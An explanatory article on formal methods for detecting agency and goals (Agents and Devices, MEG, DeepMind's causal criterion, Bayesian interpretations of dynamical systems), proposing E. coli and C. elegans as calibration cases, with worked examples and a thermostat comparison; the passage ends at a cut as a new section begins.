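# Testing formal methods of agency detection on bacteria and the worm C. elegans

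## The question and the two organisms

Agency detection is the attempt to determine, from a system's behaviour or internal structure, whether it pursues a goal and, if so, which one. People often do this informally, as when biologists speak of a bacterium looking for sugar or economists of what a market expects. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, want a mathematical test. *Defining agents*, a page setting out one research programme, argues that agents are dangerous, so a formal criterion for whether an AI system is or contains an agent would be useful. Searching for an agent would probably also reveal where the system represents its values. Google DeepMind (2022) proposed one such criterion, which defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the influence of their actions on the world changes.

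Methods of this kind produce goal attributions, which are claims that a particular system pursues a particular goal. They are intended for systems whose workings nobody understands. If a method attributes a goal to a large neural network, no one can check independently whether the attribution is right. Makers of measuring instruments handle this problem by calibration. They run the instrument on cases whose answers they already know and record how often, and in what way, it errs. Calibration requires ground truth, an answer established independently of the instrument. Toy programs supply some, because a programmer has written the goal in by hand, but usually in the same mathematical terms that the method assumes, which makes the test easy. Living organisms are not specified in those terms, and biologists understand a few of them very well.

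### The bacterium and the worm

*Escherichia coli* is a single-celled gut bacterium a few thousandths of a millimetre long, with about 4,400 genes and no nervous system. It finds food by chemotaxis, movement guided by chemical concentration. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who proposed the bacterium as a test case, explained the process in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. At the scale of one cell, any measurement of the sugar gradient is extremely noisy, so the cell tracks the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the trend is upward, but if the trend turns downward it stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. This behaviour is enough to bring a tray of bacteria to a sugar cube dropped into it.

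The machinery behind this is a short chain of chemical reactions. Receptors on the cell's surface register sugar molecules, and an adaptation mechanism returns the signal to its baseline if the concentration merely stays high, so that the cell responds to change. (Wentworth described the memory as phosphate groups on the receptor. In the textbook account methyl groups hold the memory, and phosphate groups carry the signal onwards to the motors.)

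*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite, the form most laboratories study, has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them. The worm steers by smell, taste and temperature, and it learns from experience. The map leaves out how strongly most connections act and whether they excite or inhibit, so it is not a working model. The worm's mechanism is therefore less completely understood than the bacterium's, but the worm has much more behaviour on which to test a method.

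How both organisms navigate is well established, but researchers dispute whether this settles what their goals are, or whether they have any.

### Goals, beliefs and information in small numbers

The formal methods borrow their vocabulary from decision theory, statistics and information theory. A few invented numbers are enough to introduce it.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much a system is taken to want it. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an encyclopedia entry on idealised agents, adds that ranking the outcomes is not enough, because the numbers have to combine with probabilities. Suppose a worm's utilities are 1 for 20°C, 0.5 for 15°C and 0 for 25°C. A gamble with a 60% chance of 20°C and a 40% chance of 25°C has an expected utility (the sum of each utility weighted by its probability) of 0.6, so the worm would choose it over a certain 15°C.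 If the utility of 15°C were 0.8 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the worm would choose the certain 15°C.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a bacterium might tumble with probability 0.1 if the sugar concentration has risen over the last second, and with probability 0.5 if it has fallen. This rule contains no goal, and describing the cell this way treats it as a device, a system with a direct rule from inputs to outputs. If we say instead that the cell swims in order to reach sugar, we treat it as an agent and describe it by what it optimises. Agency is hard to detect largely because both descriptions can fit the same swimming tracks.

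The cell cannot directly observe whether it is heading up the gradient, so its heading is a hidden state about which it has only noisy evidence. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief on such evidence: multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Suppose up and down start out equally likely, and a reading shows a rise 60% of the time when the cell swims up and 40% when it swims down. After one rise, the probability of "up" is 0.6. After a second independent rise, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. A procedure that updates such an estimate as readings arrive is called a filter. A filter does not need to carry out explicit arithmetic, since a chemical concentration could track the estimate by rising and falling with it.

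Put hidden states together with actions and the result is a partially observed decision process, or POMDP. To specify one, a modeller lists:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions available;
- the probability that each action turns one state into another;
- the probability of each observation in each state;
- the reward attached to each state and action.

The best policy in a POMDP depends on the agent's belief because the agent can't observe the true state directly. Here the cell's belief would be 0.69, and the policy would set the probability of a tumble at that level of confidence.

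Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and infers the reward or utility function under which that behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. For example, a worm might choose ten times between a warm plate and a cool one, and pick the warm one eight times. Hypothesis A gives warmth a utility of 1 and coolness 0, and hypothesis B swaps them. If the worm picks each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the option's utility, it would choose the warm plate 73% of the time under A and 27% under B. The observed choices are therefore *e*⁶, or about 400, times as probable under A as under B. This inference depends on the assumption that the animal tends towards what it prefers. If it tended instead towards what it values least, B would explain the same record exactly as well as A does under the original assumption. Real creatures do not behave that way, but they do err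 systematically, and an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research, describes correcting for such biases as hard and subject to an impossibility result.

The last two quantities come from information theory. The first, entropy, measures uncertainty. For possibilities with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log *p*. The unit is the bit if the logarithms are base 2, and the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. The cell's initial fifty-fifty belief about its heading has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. After two noisy readings that both indicate a rise, the entropy falls to about 0.89 bits.

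Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum of *P* log (*P*/*Q*), which is the average penalty for predicting with *Q* when events follow *P*. For the cell that tumbles with probability 0.1, predicting with a coin flip gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits per decision. If the cell instead tumbles with probability 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. Because the measure is not symmetric, anyone who uses it has to state which distribution is the reference.

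### Where the proposal came from

Wentworth came to the subject from systems biology. He told Filan in the AXRP interview that biologists always describe *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions. But the models they write down are dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop, and nobody has a procedure for deriving the goals from the equations.

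He first turned this into a challenge in a very short post, "The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment", dated 16 December 2018 on GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative front end to the discussion forum LessWrong. The reader plays the AI and must put some bacteria under a microscope, zoom in on four or five cells and satisfy their values, using whatever method the reader has in mind for aligning an AI with human values.

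Wentworth anticipated three objections. The first is that the cells just want to reproduce. He replied that evolution optimises for reproduction, while the cell carries a frozen approximation of that goal that worked in its ancestral environments, and that this approximation is the thing to serve, even in new environments. The second is that the cells have no consistent values and merely execute hardcoded algorithms. He replied that humans lack consistent values too. The third is that the cells are too simple to learn or reflect. He replied that humans will probably hit the same limit once the computational burden grows large enough.

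Six months later, on 27 June 2019, he asked the question more precisely in *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*. He imagined a complete physical model of the bacterium, including the function of every gene, the rate of every reaction and the physics of every membrane and motor, that could predict the result of every experiment. He argued that there are strong reasons to expect the cell's information processing to approximate Bayesian reasoning and its decisions to approximately maximise some expected utility. If so, it should be possible to derive the cell's world-model and utility function from the physics. He asked, "What equations do we even need to solve?" and raised the same question about financial markets, a fully mapped human brain and a trained neural network.

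A commenter objected that the word "approximates" was misleading, because in so loose a sense one could call a single neuron a Bayesian reasoner, or say that a robot built to shoot at blue things maximises a utility function. The same commenter linked to an argument that behaviour alone cannot determine a utility function, because nobody observes what the system would have done in other circumstances. Wentworth answered that this treats the agent as a black box. Someone who knows the internal mechanism can work out the counterfactual behaviour directly, and can check even an odd hypothesis, such as a preference for travelling in circles, against the computation the system performs. He said inverse reinforcement learning differs from this approach because it uses only the system's outputs.

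This exchange is the best argument for using organisms. A researcher can give a method only the swimming tracks of *E. coli*, then compare its output with the known chemistry. But the reply does not settle the complaint about "approximates". Even when researchers can see what computation takes place, they still have to decide how close it must be to Bayesian reasoning to count as approximating it.

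The third post, "Characterizing Real-World Agents as a Research Meta-Strategy", which GreaterWrong (2019) lists under 8 October, turned the example into a research method. The researcher applies the best available theory of agency to a real system that seems to pursue goals, and repairs the theory where it fails. Wentworth had already tried this on financial markets. Coherence theorems, the standard mathematical case for expected utility, imply that a system from which no one can extract free money must act as if it maximised a utility function. Markets nearly meet this condition, but in general they have no such function. In an example Wentworth gave Filan, a market's traders together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and trade until they hold 150 of each. Whether they will then swap the shares one for one or two for one depends on the trades they made along the way, because those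 trades determine which traders have grown rich. The theorems had tacitly assumed that preferences do not depend on history.

That is the closest thing to a worked example of testing a theory of agency on a natural system. Wentworth took the mismatch as a fault in the theory, but another reader could have taken it as evidence that markets are not agents. If a bacterium "fails" a measure of goal-directedness, that could likewise mean either that the measure is faulty or that the bacterium is not goal-directed.

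Wentworth returned to the bacterium in *The Plan*, his research overview of December 2021, which lists problems he thought the field did not yet know how to frame. The first is "Is an e-coli an agent?" Does it have a world-model, a utility function or some other kind of goal, and if so, what is it? In an interview the following year, Filan questioned the relevance of *E. coli*, since a very powerful AI might resemble an ideal agent much more than it resembles a bacterium. Wentworth replied that the ideal is a limiting case which real agents approach to different degrees, and that theorists learn what the ideal should look like by studying real agents. His own work then moved to other questions, and *The Plan 2025 Update* describes several years spent mainly on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts.

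### What the first readers objected

The strongest objection to the E-Coli Test was that we can ask humans, but not bacteria, what they want. A commenter pointed out that one can show a person a menu of slightly wiser versions of themselves and let them choose the one that best captures their real values. The chosen version can then choose again, and the process repeats. It might stall or produce crazy results, but with *E. coli* it cannot even begin, so failure on the bacterium is little evidence about the prospects with people. Wentworth agreed that the cell is useless for reasoning directly about schemes built on repeated human reflection. But he added that if researchers lack the tools to think about the values of a single cell, they presumably also lack the tools to tell whether such a process ends up anywhere near human values.

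Another commenter listed three ways an AI's situation differs from a bacterium's: people will know that the AI exists, will have designed it, and can answer its questions. Wentworth accepted the first two and rejected the last. He argued that a communication gap exists in either case and that crossing it is the AI's job, whether the answer is a typed yes or no or a cell swimming up one of two channels on a microfluidic chip. One common design for such chips holds a steady chemical gradient between parallel channels while a microscope records the cells' tracks. The commenter still disagreed, because engineers can build a communication protocol into an AI but would first have to discover one in *E. coli*.

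The objection from asking largely succeeds as a criticism of the original test, since many proposals for aligning AI depend on human feedback and a bacterium cannot give any comparable feedback. The objection has much less force against using organisms to check detection methods. A method that infers goals from behaviour or mechanism does not need the subject to report what its goals are.

Other readers doubted that there was anything to find in bacteria. One wrote that a correct function for computing a system's desires should be undefined for a bacterium. Another thought that bacteria probably have no values and proposed mice instead, though roundworms might also do because it is more conceivable that they have preferences. A third asked whether the values in question were those of each cell or of the population on the slide.

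Only one reader proposed a procedure. Researchers would isolate each of the cell's one to four thousand kinds of protein and list its effects on the cell's chemistry. They would keep the effects that ten or more proteins produce redundantly and arrange these in a graph of causes and effects. The conditions with many causes and few further effects would be the most likely final goals. The commenter estimated that this would take a research team several years, and admitted to assuming that the cell's behaviour reflects its values. A more obvious weakness is that redundancy marks whatever the cell needs to survive, which may not be what its behaviour aims at. The commenter had no case with a known answer to test the procedure on, and so could not distinguish the two.

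### From satisfying a cell to naming its goal

To pass the E-Coli Test, someone must find the cell's values, extend them to environments the cell has never encountered, and then act on them well. The calibration question is whether a formal method attributes a goal to a bacterium or a worm, and whether that goal is the right one. This is narrower than the E-Coli Test and closer to the question in *The Plan*. Answering it doesn't require acting on the cell's values, and "no goal" is an admissible answer.

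Wentworth's distinction between evolution's objective and the cell's own still applies to the narrower question, and here it can be tested by experiment. *E. coli* swims towards α-methylaspartate, a chemical relative of the amino acid aspartate, although it cannot use it as food. A method applied only to tracks from the cell's natural surroundings might give the result that the cell seeks food. With tracks from a gradient of α-methylaspartate, that result would have to change, and a researcher who knows the receptor could predict how.

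No one appears to have published a study that calibrates a measure of agency designed for AI by running it on bacteria or C. elegans. The relevant evidence comes from work done for other purposes, by physicists who asked how close bacterial steering comes to the optimum and neuroscientists who fitted value functions to the tracks of worms.

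## How formal methods decide whether a system is an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the system's make-up. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. Supposing that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not help, because it leaves the stone's parabolic path unexplained, and Newton's laws predict that path directly.

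Researchers have built at least four formal methods on this idea or in response to it. The methods require different data and leave different choices to the analyst. They give different answers even on whether a thermostat is an agent.

### Two rival explanations of one record

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the two stances into competing statistical hypotheses. The data are a record of a system's inputs and outputs at each time step, so the analyst must first decide where the system ends and its environment begins.

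The first hypothesis is that the system is a device, a function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next output. The analyst chooses a collection of devices and gives each a prior weight. The probability of the record under this hypothesis, *M*d, is a mixture, or weighted sum, of the probabilities that the individual devices give it.

The second hypothesis is that the system is an agent. The analyst lists candidate utility functions, models how actions change the environment, and calculates the best action in every situation for each function. Since real agents make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so they average over all values from 0 to 1.

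This average is simple to calculate when a system has two possible actions, one of which is always better. If the system takes the better action *k* times in *T* steps, the probability of its record is 1/[(*T* + 1) × *C*], where *C* is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. A system that takes the better action ten times out of ten gets 1/11, and one that takes it eight times gets 1/495. Coin flips would give any particular ten-step record a probability of 1/1,024. A weighted sum of these probabilities over all the candidate goals gives *M*g, the probability of the record under the agent hypothesis.

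The output comes from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds:

P(agent | record) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

An entirely reactive system can still be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

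The test environment is a grid world, a small simulated maze with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path that the experimenter chooses. The device family predicts each move from two facts: what kind of cell the triangle faces (six possibilities) and which way it last moved (four). This makes 24 contexts, and the method learns a separate distribution of moves for each. The agent family has four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under both hypotheses. The hypothesis with the lower value explains the path better.

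| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can switch, 92.1 if not | Agent if goals can switch |
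| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The difference between the costs is the logarithm of the odds, so the direct route to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by about 940 to 1, and the inefficient route to the blue balloon by about 98,000 to 1. The inefficient route is stronger evidence despite its wasted steps, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and the record is longer.

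The classification of the path with two destinations depends on whether the model lets the agent change goals. If the agent must keep a single goal throughout, the path looks badly planned and the test overwhelmingly favours "device". When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), the test favoured "agent" just as strongly. A model of an animal that feeds, flees and looks for mates would also need to let goals change.

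The random path reveals a different weakness, which is that the method assumes every record comes from an agent or a device in the analyst's two collections. Guessing each of the 100 moves with equal probabilities would score 138.6, where lower is better. Both hypotheses score worse than that, so neither explains the path. The device family gets a probability of 92% only because it did slightly less badly than the agent family. Anyone using the method should therefore check the scores as well as the final probability.

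In principle, the analyst could avoid choosing a collection of devices by including every computable one and giving a program of length *L* bits a weight of 2 to the power −*L*. But this largely removes the distinction between agents and devices, because one fixed program can work out the best action for any goal. Any agent can therefore be rewritten as a device whose description is longer by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. This would give the agent hypothesis an unfair advantage, because its planning time is not penalised, and almost anything could look like an agent. To offset this, they propose penalising the length of the goal's description twice. The analyst still has to set the balance between the two hypotheses by hand.

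### How much better a goal predicts than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, scored systems by degree instead of classifying them as agents or devices. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts a system's decisions by assuming the system pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

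The analyst begins with a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, and marks one or more variables as the decisions. The analyst also chooses a utility function that depends on other variables in the model. To score the system, the analyst needs to know what behaviour the utility function predicts. An agent can pursue a goal imperfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, not only the highest. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that achieves exactly that average utility. These policies form the maximum-entropy policy set, which covers every level of competence without assuming anything else about how the agent behaves.

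The score comes from whichever member of the set predicts the real system best:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(decision | situation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, the sum runs over the decisions, and *n* is the number of options at each decision. The expectation E averages over the situations and decisions that the real system produces. If the analyst has only recorded tracks and not the policy, they can replace the expectation with an average over the tracks.

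MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. Reaching the cheese gives a utility of +1, and missing it gives −1. Because the mouse makes only one decision, each maximum-entropy policy chooses an action with probability proportional to *e* raised to β times the action's expected utility. The rationality parameter β is zero for random behaviour and infinite for perfect behaviour. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the policy that best predicts it has β = log 2, which also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that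 always went to the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69.

They prove three properties of the score:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never below zero, which is what uniformly random behaviour gets, and never above the sum of log *n* over the decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the one policy that is best for the utility function.
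- A system gets zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect.

The first property matters because researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning often put a utility function directly into the exponential formula with a fixed β. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, this gives an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, although the mouse's preferences and behavior are the same. MEG avoids this problem because it adjusts β to fit the behavior.

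But the multiplier can also be negative, which reverses the preferences in a utility function. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.2 therefore gets the same score, 0.19, as one that goes towards it with probability 0.8, and a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the maximum score for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They also offer a simple correction that makes the score negative whenever the system does worse than random behaviour would. They left it out of their own calculations for simplicity, but it is needed to identify which goal a system pursues.

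The analyst often does not know which utility function to test, so MEG takes the highest score over a class of them. In the mouse example, any utility function that depends only on the cheese amounts to the mouse liking the cheese, disliking it or not caring about it. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and a computer adjusts the network and β together to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck before it reaches the highest score, so its result is only a lower bound.

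Researchers who search more widely for a system's goal must also decide how far ahead to look. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of a decision's influence on a distant target passes through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. Evidence of a goal for next week will therefore also appear when researchers test the variables through which the system pursues it tomorrow, so they can mistake a means for an end.

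They tested both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. The environment's reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for any other square. In one experiment they took policies that aimed for this reward and varied how often they moved at random. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 70%, the score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score with an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.1.

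At 10%, some other utility function predicted the policy's behaviour far better than the environment's reward did, even though the policy was aimed at that reward. This is probably because the formula predicts fewer mistakes where they lose more reward, as they do beside the cliff, whereas these policies made mistakes equally often everywhere. The gap matters for calibration because an organism whose errors come from molecular noise might depart from the formula in the same way.

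In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it. With an unknown utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The best policy always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. For the one-square goal, the search for a utility function reached only 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, which suggests that the search had not found the best function.

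To find the maximum-entropy policies for MEG, the analyst needs a record of the system's behaviour and must also know what other policies would have achieved. This means running those other policies in the real environment or in a simulation of it. The score applies only to the situations the system meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different parts of the environment.

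### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. This definition is the DeepMind criterion. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets it, because the firm would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

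The main example is again a mouse, this time on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also change its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

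To make this a general test, Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal model into two kinds. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a matching mechanism variable, which describes the rule behind it, such as the slipperiness of the ice, the usual location of the cheese or the mouse's own decision rule. The procedure then has four steps:

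1. The experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of the two and records whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair gives a map of which variables influence which.
2. Wherever one mechanism responds to another, the experimenter repeats the test after cutting certain links. If the ice no longer affects whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means. It continues to respond to changes in how it gets the cheese itself.
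3. The algorithm marks a variable as a utility if a decision rule responds to its mechanism for its own sake. It marks a variable as a decision if its rule responds in this way, and stops responding once the decision has no further effects.
4. Decisions and utilities that connect to each other go together as one agent.

The output is a diagram that shows every agent and its decisions and goals, or shows that there are no agents. The diagram does not represent degrees of agency.

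Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that every agent chooses optimally after every intervention, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. With fewer assumptions, the procedure still finds a decision if the agent cares enough about the result and can respond to the change, but it may also give false positives. The system must also have time to adapt, so in practice the experimenter must place the mouse on the ice repeatedly until its behaviour settles. Complete precision would require infinitely many trials.

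The procedure can find more than one agent inside a single system. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The algorithm identifies the critic as an agent that aims to predict accurately and the actor as a separate agent that aims to get high predictions. An analyst who overlooked the actor could wrongly conclude that the system does not aim to influence its surroundings. But when a robot and a person share exactly the same goal, the algorithm merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and attribute it to the case breaking one of their assumptions.

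They make two criticisms of the approach in *Agents and Devices*. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description of it is already short, so an analyst learns little by comparing descriptions. Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the lucky rock as an agent, whereas an intervention immediately distinguishes the rock from the firm.

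MacDermott and colleagues, who developed MEG partly in response to this procedure, object that the analyst decides by hand which variables count as mechanisms and that the theory never defines what a mechanism is. Their mouse in the corridor has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice, but if nobody labels any of its variables as mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agent. They also consider the procedure theoretical rather than practical. But they concede its main advantage, that a system's response to interventions may distinguish its true goal from one that merely fits its behaviour in familiar surroundings.

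### Reading internal states as beliefs

None of these methods uses information about the system's internal workings. Wentworth replied to his first critics that someone who knows the mechanism can check what the system computes, and another group of researchers has formalized this idea.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine. It has a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. They ask when someone can consistently treat the states as beliefs about something outside. An interpretation has two parts, both of which the analyst supplies:

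- a model of a hidden variable, which describes how it changes and what inputs it produces;
- an interpretation map, which matches each internal state to a probability distribution over the hidden variable.

The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state always agree with Bayes' rule. Suppose input *s* takes the machine from state *y* to state *y*′. The belief that the map assigns to *y*′ must then equal the belief it assigns to *y*, updated on *s* by Bayes' rule under the model.

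One example is a machine that only keeps a running total of its inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The analyst can treat it as comparing two hypotheses about a biased coin, which lands on +1 either 75% or 25% of the time. Each +1 is three times as likely under the first hypothesis, so a total of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.75 for that hypothesis and a total of 2 to 0.9. The total therefore always matches the correct belief.

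A slightly more complex machine keeps separate counts of +1 and −1. Virgo and colleagues show that an analyst can treat it as estimating the coin's bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same machine also supports the two-hypothesis reading, because the difference between the counts can be calculated from them. The machine's internal workings can't determine which reading is correct, but Virgo and colleagues suggest that wider facts might, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

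Neither reading has to be true of the world, because consistency depends only on the machine. The machine may hold "beliefs" about a coin even when its inputs come from something else.

A Bayesian reasoner of this kind has no goals and takes no actions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added both. They work with Moore machines, whose output depends only on their current internal state, and they replace the simple model with a full POMDP that includes actions and rewards. A machine counts as solving the POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its states must update as correct beliefs about the hidden variable, and its output in each state must be the best action for the belief attached to that state:

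output(*m*) = π\*(belief(*m*))

Here *m* is the machine's state and π\* is the POMDP's optimal policy. Under this definition, an agent is a machine together with a POMDP that it solves. The machine does not have to receive the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

To prove that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a textbook POMDP with two hidden states, two actions and two observations. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one of the hidden states. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above. Checking the machine is tedious but straightforward because the analyst already has the POMDP. For an unfamiliar machine, the analyst would first have to find the hidden states, the model and the rewards, and Biehl and Virgo give no algorithm for doing this.

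The definition accepts only exact Bayesian updating. Virgo and colleagues prove that for a machine with finitely many states, which interpretations are consistent depends on which changes of state are possible after each input, not on how probable they are. If every input can lead from any state to any other, however rarely, the only consistent interpretations attach the same belief to every state. Molecular machinery is noisy, so this result could rule out any realistic model of a cell. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, but the definition does not cover it.

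Without noise, the test can be too easy to pass. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), from the same research programme, the formal conditions for a consistent Bayesian interpretation are relatively weak. In control theory, under suitable assumptions, a controller that successfully cancels out disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every such model also supports a Bayesian interpretation. But the beliefs in that interpretation change only because the controller expects the world to change, never because of an observation. A system can therefore pass the formal test for holding beliefs without learning from evidence.

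### One thermostat, four answers

A thermostat is simple enough to test with all four methods. Suppose it measures the temperature every minute, and switches the heater on if the room is below 20°C and off if it is above. Over 100 minutes it gets 50 cold readings and 50 warm ones, because people open and close the windows. Its possible goal is to move the room towards 20°C.

Two variants of this thermostat show how the methods differ. In the first, an electrician has mistakenly connected it to an air conditioner, so "on" cools the room. In the second, a worn relay makes it switch the wrong way at random in one minute out of a hundred. The readings are evenly split in both cases. The verdict in the third row is the published one, and the other entries come from applying each method's definitions.

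| Method | Ordinary thermostat | Connected to an air conditioner | Wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | 40% or 90% likely to be an agent, depending on the device family | The same | 40% or 81% |
| MacDermott and colleagues (MEG) | 0.69 nats, the maximum | 0.69 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless its design process is included | The same | The same |
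| Biehl and Virgo | An agent, given a suitable POMDP | An agent, given the same POMDP | Not an agent |

For the first row, suppose the analyst considers three goals: moving towards 20°C, getting as warm as possible and getting as cool as possible. Only the first fits the record, so the agent hypothesis gives the record a probability of about 1/3 × 1/101, or 1/303. If the device family learns a separate error rate for each reading, as in the grid world, the device hypothesis gives the record a probability of 1/51 × 1/51, or 1/2,601, and the probability of "agent" is 90%. If the analyst instead uses the four fixed rules that connect two readings to two actions, with one error rate for all of them, the device hypothesis gives the record a probability of about 1/202, and the probability of "agent" falls to 40%.

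Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The calculation supports this placement, and also the complaint that their method reveals little about systems with few possible behaviours.

The air conditioner does not change the result of the first two methods, which counts against both because the miswired thermostat takes the wrong action every time. MEG treats always failing like always succeeding, and the other method's average over ε includes an agent that always chooses the worse of two actions.

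Kenton and colleagues test for agency with almost the same change. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching as before, so by their test it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished policy, whose rules no longer change, generally does not. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

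For the fourth method, the analyst can take "on" to mean certainty that the room is cold and "off" to mean certainty that it is warm. The POMDP has a perfectly accurate sensor and rewards heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. The thermostat collects the full reward every minute, so it solves this POMDP. Virgo and colleagues describe a similar machine with a third state for not knowing. The interpretation depends only on the thermostat, not on what "on" actually does to the room. With the worn relay, however, either reading can lead to either state, so both states must stand for the same belief, and one belief cannot justify two different actions. The fault therefore changes this method's verdict from yes to no, although it lowers the MEG score by less than a tenth.

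Other researchers use different criteria for agency. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat fails the minimum requirements for an agent because it compares the temperature with a setting but does not assess what matters. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* comes from a research programme with a more permissive view, in which it is useful to have a theory that explains in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent.

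### What an organism can test

The methods fall into three groups based on what they require from the system under study. These requirements determine which experiments on an organism could check the methods.

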